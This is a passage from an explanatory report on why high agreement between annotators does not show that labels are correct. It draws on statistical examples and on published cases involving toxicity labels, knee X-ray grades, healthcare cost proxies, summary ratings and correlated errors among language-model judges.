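| Each annotator errs separately on 2% of all posts | 96.08% | 98% |
| Both guess on the same unclear 4% of posts and make no other errors | 98% | 99% |
| Both mislabel the same 2% of posts and make no other errors | 100% | 100% |

The annotators in the second row find the same posts difficult, which is enough to halve the estimated error rate even though they share no belief or prejudice. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, raises this concern about attempts to estimate how often judges and juries reach the wrong verdict. Trials differ in difficulty and in the strength of the evidence, so it is doubtful that a judge or jury has the same chance of error in every case.

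The assumption that annotators err independently is more plausible for some labels than for others. Thomas and colleagues distinguish tasks that need little interpretation, such as noting whether a tutor used a student's name, from tasks such as recognising "productive struggle". Mistakes on the first kind are often lapses of attention, and two annotators have little reason to lapse on the same item. On tasks that need interpretation, annotators rely on their knowledge and expectations, which people from the same community or training course tend to share, so they may make the same mistakes. Agreement is therefore fairly good evidence that a panel has correctly noted the use of names, but much weaker evidence that it has correctly recognised offensiveness.

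### How a shared misreading can raise kappa

An invented example can show how misleading an agreement score can be. Groups A and B have each written 500 posts, of which 50 are offensive. Two annotators label all 1,000 posts, and each slips at random on 2% of them, independently of the other. In the first version, they make no other mistakes. In the second, 90 of group B's 450 benign posts contain a harmless dialect phrase that both annotators take for an insult. They still slip 2% of the time, so occasionally one of them labels such a post benign by accident.

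| | No misreading, all posts | Shared misreading, all posts | Shared misreading, group A | Shared misreading, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected agreement | 96.08% | 96.08% | 96.08% | 96.08% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy of each annotator | 98% | 89% | 98% | 81% |
| Benign posts wrongly flagged | 2% | 12% | 2% | 21% |
| Offensive posts missed | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

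The misreading leaves percent agreement unchanged, since the annotators still differ only when one of them slips. Kappa rises from 0.81 to 0.88 because of the prevalence effect described in the previous section. Each annotator now flags about 20% of posts instead of about 12%, so the agreement expected by chance falls from 0.79 to 0.68. Both kappa values are "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. The formula that assumes independent errors gives an accuracy of 98% in both versions, but the true accuracy in the second is 89%. Annotators with 89% accuracy and independent errors would agree on only about 81% of posts.

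These numbers also don't support the third premise, that correct labels are unbiased. Calculating kappa separately for each group could mislead an auditor who was checking for bias, because kappa is higher for group B (0.90) than for group A (0.81), even though the annotators wrongly flag B's benign posts about ten times as often as A's. Among the posts that one annotator flags, about 84% of A's are really offensive, compared with 34% of B's.

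Adding more annotators who misread the phrase in the same way would not solve the problem. A majority vote among many of them would remove nearly all random slips, so the share of group A's benign posts wrongly flagged would approach zero. Group B's share would fall only from 21% to 20%, because the panel would still misread 90 of the group's 450 benign posts.

Adding an annotator who knows the dialect would help in principle, but the usual quality checks would rate that person poorly. Suppose a third annotator reads the phrase correctly and mislabels 2% of posts by accident. Fleiss' kappa would fall from 0.88 for the original two annotators to 0.67 for all three. The majority vote would overrule the third annotator on nearly all of the 90 posts, and a team that removes annotators for dissenting would remove the most accurate one. The Dawid and Skene method would also treat the 90 posts as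 offensive. With enough data, it would therefore estimate that the third annotator misses about 47% of offensive posts, when the true rate is 2%.

Whether the third premise holds for a dataset with no mistakes depends on what its labels are supposed to be correct about. Jacobs and Wallach discuss US healthcare models that select patients for extra care, using future healthcare costs as a measure of need. A cost record can be accurate to the dollar, and two clerks would copy it identically. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black and white patients with comparable past needs had very different past costs, partly because costs also depend on access to care. In one model they analysed, only 18% of the patients selected for extra care were Black. The labels could be entirely correct as records of cost but biased as measures of need. A provider that infers the absence of bias from correctness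 must therefore mean that its labels are correct about the concept that matters for the decision.

### Why the labels alone cannot settle the matter

A sceptic could object that the example only works because it stipulates the truth. Perhaps the phrase really is an insult and the annotators read it correctly. In that case, group B wrote 140 offensive posts instead of 50, and the annotators were right on 98% of them. The table of labels for B's posts would then look like this on average:

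| Labels for group B's 500 posts | If the 90 posts are benign and misread | If the 90 posts are offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators say offensive | 134.6 | 134.6 |
| Both say benign | 345.8 | 345.8 |
| Only annotator 1 says offensive | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Only annotator 2 says offensive | 9.8 | 9.8 |

The two columns are identical, and so are the labels on every individual post. Any statistic computed only from the labels, including percent agreement, kappa, alpha and AC1, therefore has the same value in both cases. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, meaning that two different states of the world predict exactly the same data, so no amount of that data can distinguish between them. A reader might notice that the 90 posts share a phrase, but someone who knows the dialect would still have to explain what it means.

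Yes-or-no labels from two annotators don't contain enough information to estimate how accurate each annotator is, even if their errors are independent. The labels produce four counts, three of which are free to vary once the total is known, but there are five unknowns: the share of posts that are really offensive, and each annotator's rates of false alarms and misses. A third annotator brings this to seven free counts and seven unknowns. The equations can then be solved, but only by assuming that the annotators' errors are independent, and no information remains to test that assumption.

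One way around the shortage with two annotators is to split the data into two groups. Spencer describes how Gastwirth and Sinclair (1998) did this with 411 American burglary and car-theft trials in which both the judge and the jury had given a verdict. They assumed that the share of guilty defendants differed between the two crimes but that the error rates of judges and of juries did not. They estimated that juries acquitted 19% of guilty defendants and that judges convicted no innocent ones. The second estimate had a standard error of 40 percentage points, which makes it almost worthless.

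The method has a more basic defect when a dataset may contain label bias. If a provider applied it to groups A and B, it would have to assume that annotators make errors at the same rates in both groups, which is the point in dispute. The model would fit the misread labels perfectly and return an error rate of 2% for both annotators. It would also estimate that 28% of group B's posts are offensive, compared with 10% of group A's, so the labelling bias would look like a fact about the people in group B.

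This kind of mistake usually makes annotators look better than they are. *Validity Inferences from Interobserver Agreement* (Uebersax, 1989; first published in 1988) concludes that agreement data can yield either direct estimates of accuracy or only upper bounds, depending on how the raters reach their ratings. A latent class model divides items into the classes that best explain the raters' pattern of agreement, and these may differ from the true classes. Spencer states a related mathematical result: if the truth influences the labels only through the model's classes, and the estimated error rates are not extremely high, the true error rates are at least as high as the estimated ones. The example of the 90 posts meets both conditions. The model's class consists of posts that the annotators read as offensive, and their false-alarm rate is 2% measured against that class but 12% measured against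 the truth.

Spencer illustrates the result with two studies in which researchers could check the estimates against an outside source. In one, 666 people took three tests for hearing impairment, and a reference test established who was impaired. In the other, Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau (2008) asked 954 graduates of the University of Maryland three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a poor or failing grade, then looked up the university's records.

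| | Misses, estimated | Misses, checked | False alarms, estimated | False alarms, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing test 1 | 15.9% | 33.6% | 12.9% | 40.1% |
| Hearing test 2 | 23.8% | 37.5% | 13.3% | 36.0% |
| Hearing test 3 | 10.2% | 24.9% | 31.2% | 53.7% |
| Grades question 1 | 2.1% | 26.2% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Grades question 2 | 45.1% | 59.0% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| Grades question 3 | 1.2% | 25.0% | 3.2% | 2.9% |

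The estimate was too low in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and Spencer notes that the exception is small enough to be due to chance. For the first and third questions about grades, the model estimated that only 1% to 2% of the graduates with a poor grade failed to report it, but the records showed that about a quarter did. A likely explanation is that people who had forgotten a bad grade, or preferred not to mention it, gave the same wrong answer to both questions. Neither study involved data for training AI, and one person's answers to three questions are more likely to share errors than three people's answers are. The section "Cases in which annotators agreed and the labels misled" covers annotators themselves.

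Statisticians have proposed many models that allow for dependence between errors, but each requires its own assumption about the form of that dependence. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, found that a wrong assumption can bias the estimates of accuracy, and that with only a few tests, standard checks of model fit may be unable to tell the competing models apart. Most annotation projects are in this position because they have only two or three labels per item. Pepe and Janes (2007), in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, worked out the formulas for three tests and concluded that estimates from the standard model, which assumes independence, "clearly have no basis" when that assumption fails.

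The difficulty comes from having only labels, and a modest amount of other information can help considerably. According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Albert and Dodd later found that knowing the correct answer for even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. The section "What evidence would show that labelled data is fit for purpose" covers how a provider could obtain such answers.

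### What low agreement shows

Low agreement limits how accurate labels can be, but high agreement does not establish that they are correct. If each item has a single correct label, two annotators who label it differently cannot both be right. Their average accuracy is therefore at most (1 + P) / 2, where P is the proportion of items on which they agree, whether or not their errors are independent. For example, annotators who agree on 70% of posts are right on at most 85% of them on average. Classical test theory sets a similar limit for numerical measurements, whose correlation with what they are supposed to measure cannot exceed the square root of their reliability. A rating with a reliability of 0.49 cannot have a correlation with the truth above 0.7.

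High agreement between annotators limits how accurate they can be on average, but guarantees almost no minimum accuracy. Two annotators who agree on 96.08% of yes-or-no labels could be right on as many as 98.04% of posts on average, or on as few as 1.96%. Assuming that their errors are independent gives an estimate of 98%, which is almost the highest accuracy the labels allow.

The ceiling also applies only to individual annotators, not to final labels that combine several annotators' judgments. Suppose nine annotators label a balanced set of posts, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Any two of them agree on only 68% of the posts, and their kappa is 0.36, which is "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale. Yet the majority vote is right on 98% of the posts. The two annotators who misread the dialect phrase have a kappa of 0.88, but adding more annotators like them would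 never raise the accuracy of the final labels above 91%.

Klie and colleagues treat reliability as necessary for validity, but not all methodologists do. Some use "validity" to mean only the absence of systematic error, so unreliable scores can still be valid if they are right on average. This definition is of little use when one annotator supplies each label, because each mistake goes straight into the data. It becomes more reasonable as the number of labels per item grows, because random errors then tend to cancel out.

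Low agreement scores can also result from the way a team records its labels. Thomas and colleagues give the example of two people marking when a student makes an error in a recorded lesson. If one marks the moment the student speaks and the other marks the tutor's reaction five seconds later, their labels fall on different lines of the transcript and count as disagreements, though both noticed the same error. In one set of classroom videos, annotators often agreed on more than 90% of labels while kappa was low, and the researchers attributed this to small differences in timing. Such disagreements do limit how accurate the labels can be, but only about the exact second of an event, which may not matter for the system trained on the data.

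For training data, the pattern of the errors can matter more than their number. In their 2008 paper *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta used simulations to test whether a kappa of 0.8 guarantees usable data. They generated 3,000 artificial items, each with one feature and a correct label from five categories, and then corrupted the labels to imitate human annotators. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted items and tested it on the remaining 1,000 twice, once against the corrupted labels, the only ones a real project would have, and once against the correct labels. They repeated this for 200 levels of corruption, with kappa ranging from 0 to 1, and for eight strengths of the relationship between the feature and the label.

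When the corruption was random, the network did better against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones. It had not learned the errors, because they contained no pattern, and some of its apparent mistakes were mistakes in the test labels. In a second set of simulations, the artificial annotators overused the least common label, which Reidsma and Carletta consider a realistic fault. For example, an annotator who hears "yeah" many times in a conversation may habitually mark it as agreement when the speaker often only means "I'm listening". The network learned the habit, and because the test labels contained it too, measured performance exceeded real performance at lower values of kappa. With a very strong relationship between feature and label, the overestimate began once kappa fell below about 0.55. With moderate or strong relationships, it happened at values the field considers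 tolerable, and with a weak one it could happen even above 0.8.

These simulations used one feature and one kind of error at a time, whereas real annotators make a mixture of errors. Reidsma and Carletta report that the general pattern did not depend on the size of the dataset or on using kappa instead of alpha, but they do not know how strong the relationships in real data are. The same mechanism would operate in the offensive-post filter. A filter that imitated the annotators perfectly, except for their random slips, would score 98% against one annotator's labels whether or not the annotators had misread the dialect phrase. It would be right on every post if they had read the phrase correctly, but if they had misread it, the filter would be right on 91% of posts and would flag a fifth of group B's benign posts.

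Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for patterns in disagreement by taking only the items on which two annotators disagree and testing whether one annotator's labels are related to the other's. Random disagreements should show no relation, but one should appear if, for example, one annotator tends to label rhetorical questions as yes/no questions. The test needs at least three categories, because with two, one annotator's label in a disagreement always determines the other's. Reidsma and Carletta warn that finding no relation doesn't rule out a pattern, particularly if few items have more than one label. The test also couldn't find the misread dialect phrase, since the annotators disagree about those 90 posts only when one of them slips.

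## Cases in which annotators agreed and the labels misled

The misread dialect phrase in the previous section was an invented example, but researchers have documented very similar errors in real data. To find these errors, they needed evidence from outside the labels, such as patients' own reports or a second panel. Some of these cases have no published agreement score, so they show that labels can be biased but not that the annotators agreed closely.

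### Toxicity labels and African American English

The closest real counterpart involves African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans use, often on social media. Its speakers understand "I saw his ass yesterday" as a harmless way of saying "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective, an Alphabet toxicity detector trained on crowdworkers' labels, rated the first sentence 95% toxic and the second 6%.

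Sap and colleagues looked for the source of such results in two collections of tweets that researchers widely used to train toxicity filters. Davidson and colleagues published the first in 2017. It held about 25,000 tweets, and at least three crowdworkers marked each one as hate speech, offensive or neither. The second, from 2018, held about 100,000 tweets with five crowdworkers for each, and one of its categories was "abusive". Sap and colleagues used the words in each tweet to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English. That estimate correlated with the "offensive" label in the first collection (0.42) and the "abusive" label in the second (0.35).

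Such a correlation might only mean that the tweets in the dialect really were more offensive. Davidson and colleagues had found their tweets by starting from 1,000 terms in a hate speech database. Sap and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on each collection and compared its mistakes on the two dialects, using the collection's own labels as the standard.

| Training data | Dialect of the tweets | Accuracy | Wrongly flagged as offensive or abusive |
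|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 collection | African American English | 94.3% | 46.3% |
| 2017 collection | White-aligned English | 87.5% | 9.0% |
| 2018 collection | African American English | 81.4% | 26.0% |
| 2018 collection | White-aligned English | 82.7% | 4.5% |

The last column shows the share of tweets without the "offensive" or "abusive" label that the classifier put in that category. In the 2017 collection, the classifier was more accurate on tweets in African American English, even though it wrongly flagged nearly half of those that annotators had not labelled offensive. Both figures can be true only if at least 87% of the test tweets in that dialect carried the "offensive" label. An auditor who compared accuracy between the groups would have concluded that the filter favoured speakers of African American English.

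Sap and colleagues then ran the classifiers on ordinary tweets. In a collection of 56 million, the classifiers were more than twice as likely to classify a tweet as offensive or abusive if it was in African American English. In another collection, from users who had stated their race in a survey, tweets by African Americans were 1.5 times as likely to be classified as offensive. Calling this bias assumes that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects. The researchers stated this assumption, but the toxicity labels could not have confirmed it, because the labels can be the same whether annotators misread a dialect or the tweets really differ in toxicity.

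In an experiment with 1,351 tweets, separate groups of crowdworkers received different information. Workers who saw only the text labeled tweets in African American English as potentially offensive to someone 42.5% of the time. The figure was 33.1% among workers who also saw the likely dialect, and 30.1% among those encouraged to think about the author's likely race. Some of the drop may reflect a wish not to appear prejudiced, and three quarters of the workers were white. Still, the drop suggests that annotators who saw only the text all lacked the same context.

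Agreement within the experiment was only moderate. Pairs of workers agreed 76% of the time on whether a tweet could offend anyone, with a kappa of 0.48. The 2017 collection is a better example of high agreement, since Davidson and colleagues reported 92%, a figure from the crowdsourcing platform. That is less impressive once chance is considered, because about 77% of the tweets ended up labelled "offensive", and two people labelling at random at the collection's overall rates would have agreed on about 63%.

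Later research found the same bias elsewhere. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets in 2019. All five classifiers predicted abuse substantially more often in African American English. Sap and colleagues next examined the annotators themselves. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), 641 people rated 15 posts, and those who scored higher on conservatism tended to rate African American English as more toxic. The labels therefore depend partly on which attitudes are common in the panel. (Whether such differences are errors at all is the subject of "When disagreement is not error".)

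Developers can reduce the bias once they know about it. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to detect toxicity while discouraging it from relying on signs of African American English. It wrongly labeled text in the dialect as toxic substantially less often and was almost as good at detecting toxicity. But an agreement score gives developers no reason to suspect the bias.

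With newer AI systems, a related problem arises before annotation begins. Developers often test AI agents in conversations with simulated users, then have annotators or models score the results. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes research by Seshadri and colleagues that compared simulated shoppers with real people in four countries. The simulations consistently matched speakers of African American English less closely than they matched speakers of standard American English. Everyone who scores such a conversation reads the same unrealistic transcript, so the scorers may agree perfectly even though a real customer would not have talked that way.

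### Radiologists' grades and patients' pain

The evidence of high agreement on the toxicity labels is a single percentage, not corrected for chance, but kappas have been published for knee X-rays. Radiologists commonly grade knee osteoarthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which dates from 1957 and runs from 0 to 4. In the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study, two experienced readers graded the X-rays and an expert panel settled their disagreements. *Bone shape mediates the relationship between sex and incident knee osteoarthritis* reports a kappa of 0.7 for the grades. *Development of a Rapid Cartilage Damage Quantification Method* reports kappas of 0.70 to 0.88 for the grades and a related measurement. On Landis and Koch's scale, these values range from "substantial" to "almost perfect" agreement.

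Pierson and colleagues (2021) compared the grades with the pain that patients in the same study reported. On a scale of 0 to 100, Black patients' scores were on average 10.6 points worse than those of other patients. If the grades captured the damage behind this gap, it should have been much smaller among patients with the same grade. It was still 9.7 points, so the grades accounted for only 9% of it. Many researchers had attributed the extra pain in such results to causes outside the knee, such as stress, but the X-rays could also have shown damage that the grading scale doesn't measure.

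Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network on X-rays from 2,877 patients to predict the pain each patient had reported, and tested it on 1,295 others. When they adjusted for the network's predictions instead of the grades, the gap fell to 6.1 points, so the predictions accounted for 43% of it (95% confidence interval 33% to 56%). A plausible reason is that the scale was developed in white British populations. Two radiologists who apply such a scale carefully will agree about the features it counts while both leaving out any it omits.

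This result calls for caution. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, trained networks of the same design to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. This study, too, used X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, according to Dartmouth Health, where its lead researchers work. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the networks reached 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans (Medical Independent, 2025). Refried beans are not thought to change how a knee looks, so the networks had presumably picked up incidental differences, such as those between X-ray machines. A network that predicts pain could do the same.

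Pierson and colleagues checked for this problem. Their network predicted pain better than the grades did even within racial groups, and they found no sign that it depended on image artefacts or on one recruitment site. In the most convincing check, they retrained it without any Black patients, so it could not learn to associate Black patients with pain. Its predictions still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, compared with about 4.9 times when it was trained on a diverse set of the same size. The exact share, 43%, is less certain, partly because the researchers could not identify which features of the knee the network used.

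The omission may affect treatment, because patients with higher grades are more likely to receive knee replacements. In a simulation that required severe pain and severe damage for surgery, 11% of Black patients' knees qualified under the radiologists' grades and 22% under the network's. The researchers call this analysis speculative because they did not observe how surgeons decide.

### An exact record of the wrong thing

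The radiologists' grades may be correct as Kellgren–Lawrence grades, and the mistake may lie in treating them as a full measure of damage. The healthcare models from the previous section, which used patients' future costs as a measure of medical need, are a clearer example of this kind of mistake. Those labels have no agreement score because they came from records, not annotators.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the models' risk scores with evidence of patients' health in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Removing this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This case is not evidence about annotators, but it shows that a provider's labels need a validity check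 even if they are facts from a database.

### Two reliable panels that measured different things

In the cases so far, researchers compared labels with evidence of another kind. They can also compare them with labels from a second panel given the same task. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) analysed SummEval, a dataset rated by two such panels. It contains 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, written by 16 automatic systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers, given the same instructions, rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

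Both panels' average ratings of coherence were reliable, at 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers. These values are higher than a typical alpha for the same ratings because averaging cancels out individual differences. A single crowdworker's reliability was only 0.49. If the two averages measured the same quality, we would expect reliabilities this high to produce a correlation of about 0.8, but the actual correlation was 0.04.

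Narayanan then had a language model rate the summaries, as developers now often do to save money. Averaged over the four qualities, the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. A developer with only the experts' ratings could have presented the model as reasonably well validated, but would have rejected it with only the crowdworkers' ratings. Between the smallest version of the model and the largest, which was 64 times bigger, the correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded about 0.05.

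Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at more than 0.6 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not clicking at random. But they seem to have responded more to the articles than to the summaries. The source article explained 11% to 16% of the variation in their ratings, while the system that wrote the summary explained about 1%, no more than chance would produce. For the experts, the system explained 18% to 34%. Because the benchmark exists to compare systems, the crowdworkers' consistent ratings were of little use for it.

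None of this proves that the experts were right, and Narayanan doesn't claim it does. The experts also had an advantage, because they rated in two rounds and could see one another's scores before the second. Their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between the rounds, while the crowdworkers, who rated once, had an alpha of 0.49. A provider that chose the panel with the higher alpha after the experts' first round would have kept the crowdworkers.

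### Shared tastes in preference labels

Developers also use ratings like these to train chatbots. Annotators choose the better of two answers to the same question, and developers train the model to produce more answers like the chosen ones. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that annotators were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's stated views, and that they sometimes preferred a persuasive answer that agreed with a user's mistake to a correct one. In 2024, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo generated answers that varied in assertiveness and found that annotators perceived fewer factual errors in the assertive ones.

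These findings are averages over many answers, so they show that annotators lean in the same direction but not how often two annotators made the same choice. They are evidence of label bias, not of high agreement. Still, agreement scores miss this kind of bias. If most people find a confident tone convincing, their shared taste will make their choices more alike, and only a check of the facts would show that they had chosen the wrong answer.

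Agreement scores computed from some public datasets also overstate how much the annotators agreed. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two collections of human judgments about chatbots' answers, include only the three most similar of up to five judgments for each item, as Narayanan notes. The omitted judgments may include those of people who saw something the others missed.

### When the annotators are language models

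Many teams now have several language models label the same items and treat agreement as confirmation. This would be sound if models from different companies made unrelated mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on multiple-choice questions with known answers. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies.

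The pattern is even stronger in a test of Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but was often outvoted.

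Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how much a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. The reference label was the majority vote of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts such a correlation into a number of independent votes:

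effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here k is the number of annotators and r is the average correlation of their errors. For nine models, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise the number above about 2.6. Kohli's corresponding figures for human annotators were between 4.0 and 5.8 on three datasets, so people also share errors, but less than these models did. Dawid and Skene's method, which weights annotators by their estimated error rates, recovered little of what the panel had lost.

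The panel as a whole had an alpha of only 0.55, but a provider could report 100% agreement by keeping only the 319 items on which all nine models agreed. The unanimous label was wrong on about 9% of those items. If the models had made their errors independently, it would have been wrong on about one in 10,000. Some of the panel's errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. The result was similar, at 2.0 effective votes, when the models had to pick the better of two chatbot answers, so using a panel of models is not an easy way to avoid the shared tastes of human annotators.

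Models also struggle to find invalid labels when that is their only task. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models checked whether labels were valid. All 14 recognised about 58% of the valid labels but only 2% of the invalid ones, and all 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid labels. A provider using these models could have reported unanimous approval for about a quarter of its invalid labels.

A natural response is to pair models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this helps less than one would hope. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

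p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and cutting each model's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues read 15 models' judgments from their internal activity and found that correlations fell from 0.36 to 0.26 across families, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different way of reading the activity, shared acceptance rose slightly. When they used the models' written answers instead, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

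They also found a way to prove that some shared errors exist without knowing any correct answers. They asked each model about pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. This test relies on logic instead of labels, but it can't distinguish two models that accept the false claim and reject the true one from two models that are right. It is also hard to apply to offensive posts, because it is unclear what the opposite of one would be.

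### Human annotators who use a model

Annotators may be less independent than they look if they consult the same language model. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The share was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, which suggests that the others may have missed some cases. Veselovsky and colleagues had earlier estimated the share of crowdworkers who use models for writing tasks. The survey paper gives their estimate as 30% to 40%, while *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) gives it as 33% to 46%.

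All these figures concern written answers and may not apply to people who choose a label from a list. Workers who can answer with a single click may not bother to ask a model, but if they did, it would be harder to detect. The researchers in the survey mostly relied on an artificial writing style or suspiciously fast work to detect model use, and 14 of the 44 had noticed that several workers' answers were very similar. Labels have no writing style, and similar answers from several workers would raise the agreement score.

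In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced one human annotator at a time with a language model and recalculated the agreement score, alpha. For film ratings, the score stayed the same to within a small margin they had set. They could not establish this for judgments of whether political statements were true. So on some tasks, a provider or auditor who looked only at alpha could not tell whether a supposedly human panel included a model.

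Unusually repeatable labels on an interpretive task might be a warning sign that a model produced them. Shvets had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into episodes and label the function of each, then do it again weeks or months later. The expert's labels matched the earlier ones with a kappa of only 0.17 to 0.29, while three families of language models matched their own with a kappa of 0.50 to 0.85. The comparison favours the models, which repeated the task almost at once, and it involves only one human reader, so the result may not hold more widely.

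### How common shared error is

Nobody knows how often labels with a high agreement score contain a serious shared error. Estimating this would require checking a random sample of labelled datasets against outside evidence, which none of the research described here did. The cases became known because somebody suspected a problem and had the means to investigate it. Journals also tend to publish such results, so the cases probably make shared error look more common than it is among all the datasets that people have checked.

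For most datasets, however, nobody can check for shared errors. Narayanan examined 13 resources that researchers use to validate automated judges, and only SummEval allowed an item-by-item comparison of two panels. Most of the others had no second panel for the same items or included only the annotators' merged ratings. Caban surveyed 55 papers about evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement score. The sample of papers was not random either, but it suggests that shared errors could go unnoticed for a long time in much of the field.

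The human cases also differ in how well they fit "high agreement, misleading labels". The knee grades fit best, with kappas of 0.70 or more. The 2017 tweets had 92% agreement, not corrected for chance, and the SummEval panels' ratings were reliable only when averaged. The cost records had no annotators, and the research on preferences concerns average tendencies. Together, these cases are enough to refute the claim that repeatable labels must be correct, since that takes only one good counterexample, but they don't show that a particular provider's labels are probably wrong.

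Studies have measured how often language models make the same mistakes, but mainly on exam questions and constructed claims with known answers, which may not resemble a real labelling project. The models in these studies are also older than the best ones available at the end of 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so they should share fewer in total. But it is doubtful that their remaining mistakes coincide less often, since Kim and colleagues found the highest overlap among the most accurate models they tested.

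## When disagreement is not error

Low agreement does not show that labels are poor unless every item has a single correct label, though teams usually take it that way. A post that some readers find offensive and others find harmless may have no single correct label. This matters for the provider's third premise, that correct labels are unbiased, because a team that removes disagreement from its data has to decide whose reading counts as correct.

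### Five reasons why labels go wrong

Harvey and colleagues trace annotation problems to five sources, which need different remedies. The table applies their definitions to the offensive-post filter.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator does not follow the instructions | A tired annotator marks every post containing "idiot" as offensive, although the guidelines exempt jokes between friends | Give feedback, retrain or, if that fails, remove the annotator |
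| Ambiguity | The instructions do not settle the case | The guidelines do not mention quoted insults | Add a rule or refine the categories |
| Impossibility | The item contains too little information | A reply reads "You would say that", and the annotator cannot see the post above it | Show the whole thread or drop the item |
| Subjectivity | The label depends on values or beliefs | Two annotators understand a joke about religion in the same way, but only one finds it offensive | Add a rule that decides the question |
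| Annotator identity | The annotator is outside the population whose judgment the team wants | A language model answers a question about what human users prefer | Replace the annotator with someone from that population |

A team cannot tell from the agreement score which of these problems it has. The first four sources can all lower the score, while a problem with who the annotators are may not. Five copies of one language model would agree closely and still not show what human users prefer.

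Simple additions to the task help distinguish the sources of disagreement. Harvey and colleagues suggest letting annotators mark an item as impossible to label, which separates posts that lack context from posts that the guidelines fail to cover. They also recommend having annotators label some items twice, but this check is less conclusive for interpretive work. In Shvets's study of Sumerian myths, for example, the expert had written the labelling scheme and so is very unlikely to have misunderstood it, yet often chose different labels months later.

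Harvey and colleagues recommend clearer instructions as the remedy for subjectivity. That suits a team that wants annotators to apply one rule. But a team that wants to know how readers react to a joke about religion would lose that information by telling annotators what to answer.

### Labels as rules and labels as opinions

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, uses "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators' labels and reserves "error" for mistakes such as slips of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that two views cannot both hold. There is usually one answer to whether a picture contains a bird, but it is less clear whether "I'm just mad at my agent" means yes or no in reply to "Everything ok?"

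Experts can also disagree without making an error. In an example from Thomas and colleagues, one experienced teacher labels a tutor's hint as effective support and another labels it as giving away the answer. Both readings are defensible, so this is legitimate disagreement, which comes from reasonable differences in interpretation or values rather than carelessness. If the team makes the teachers discuss the hint until they agree, the final label won't show that they disagreed.

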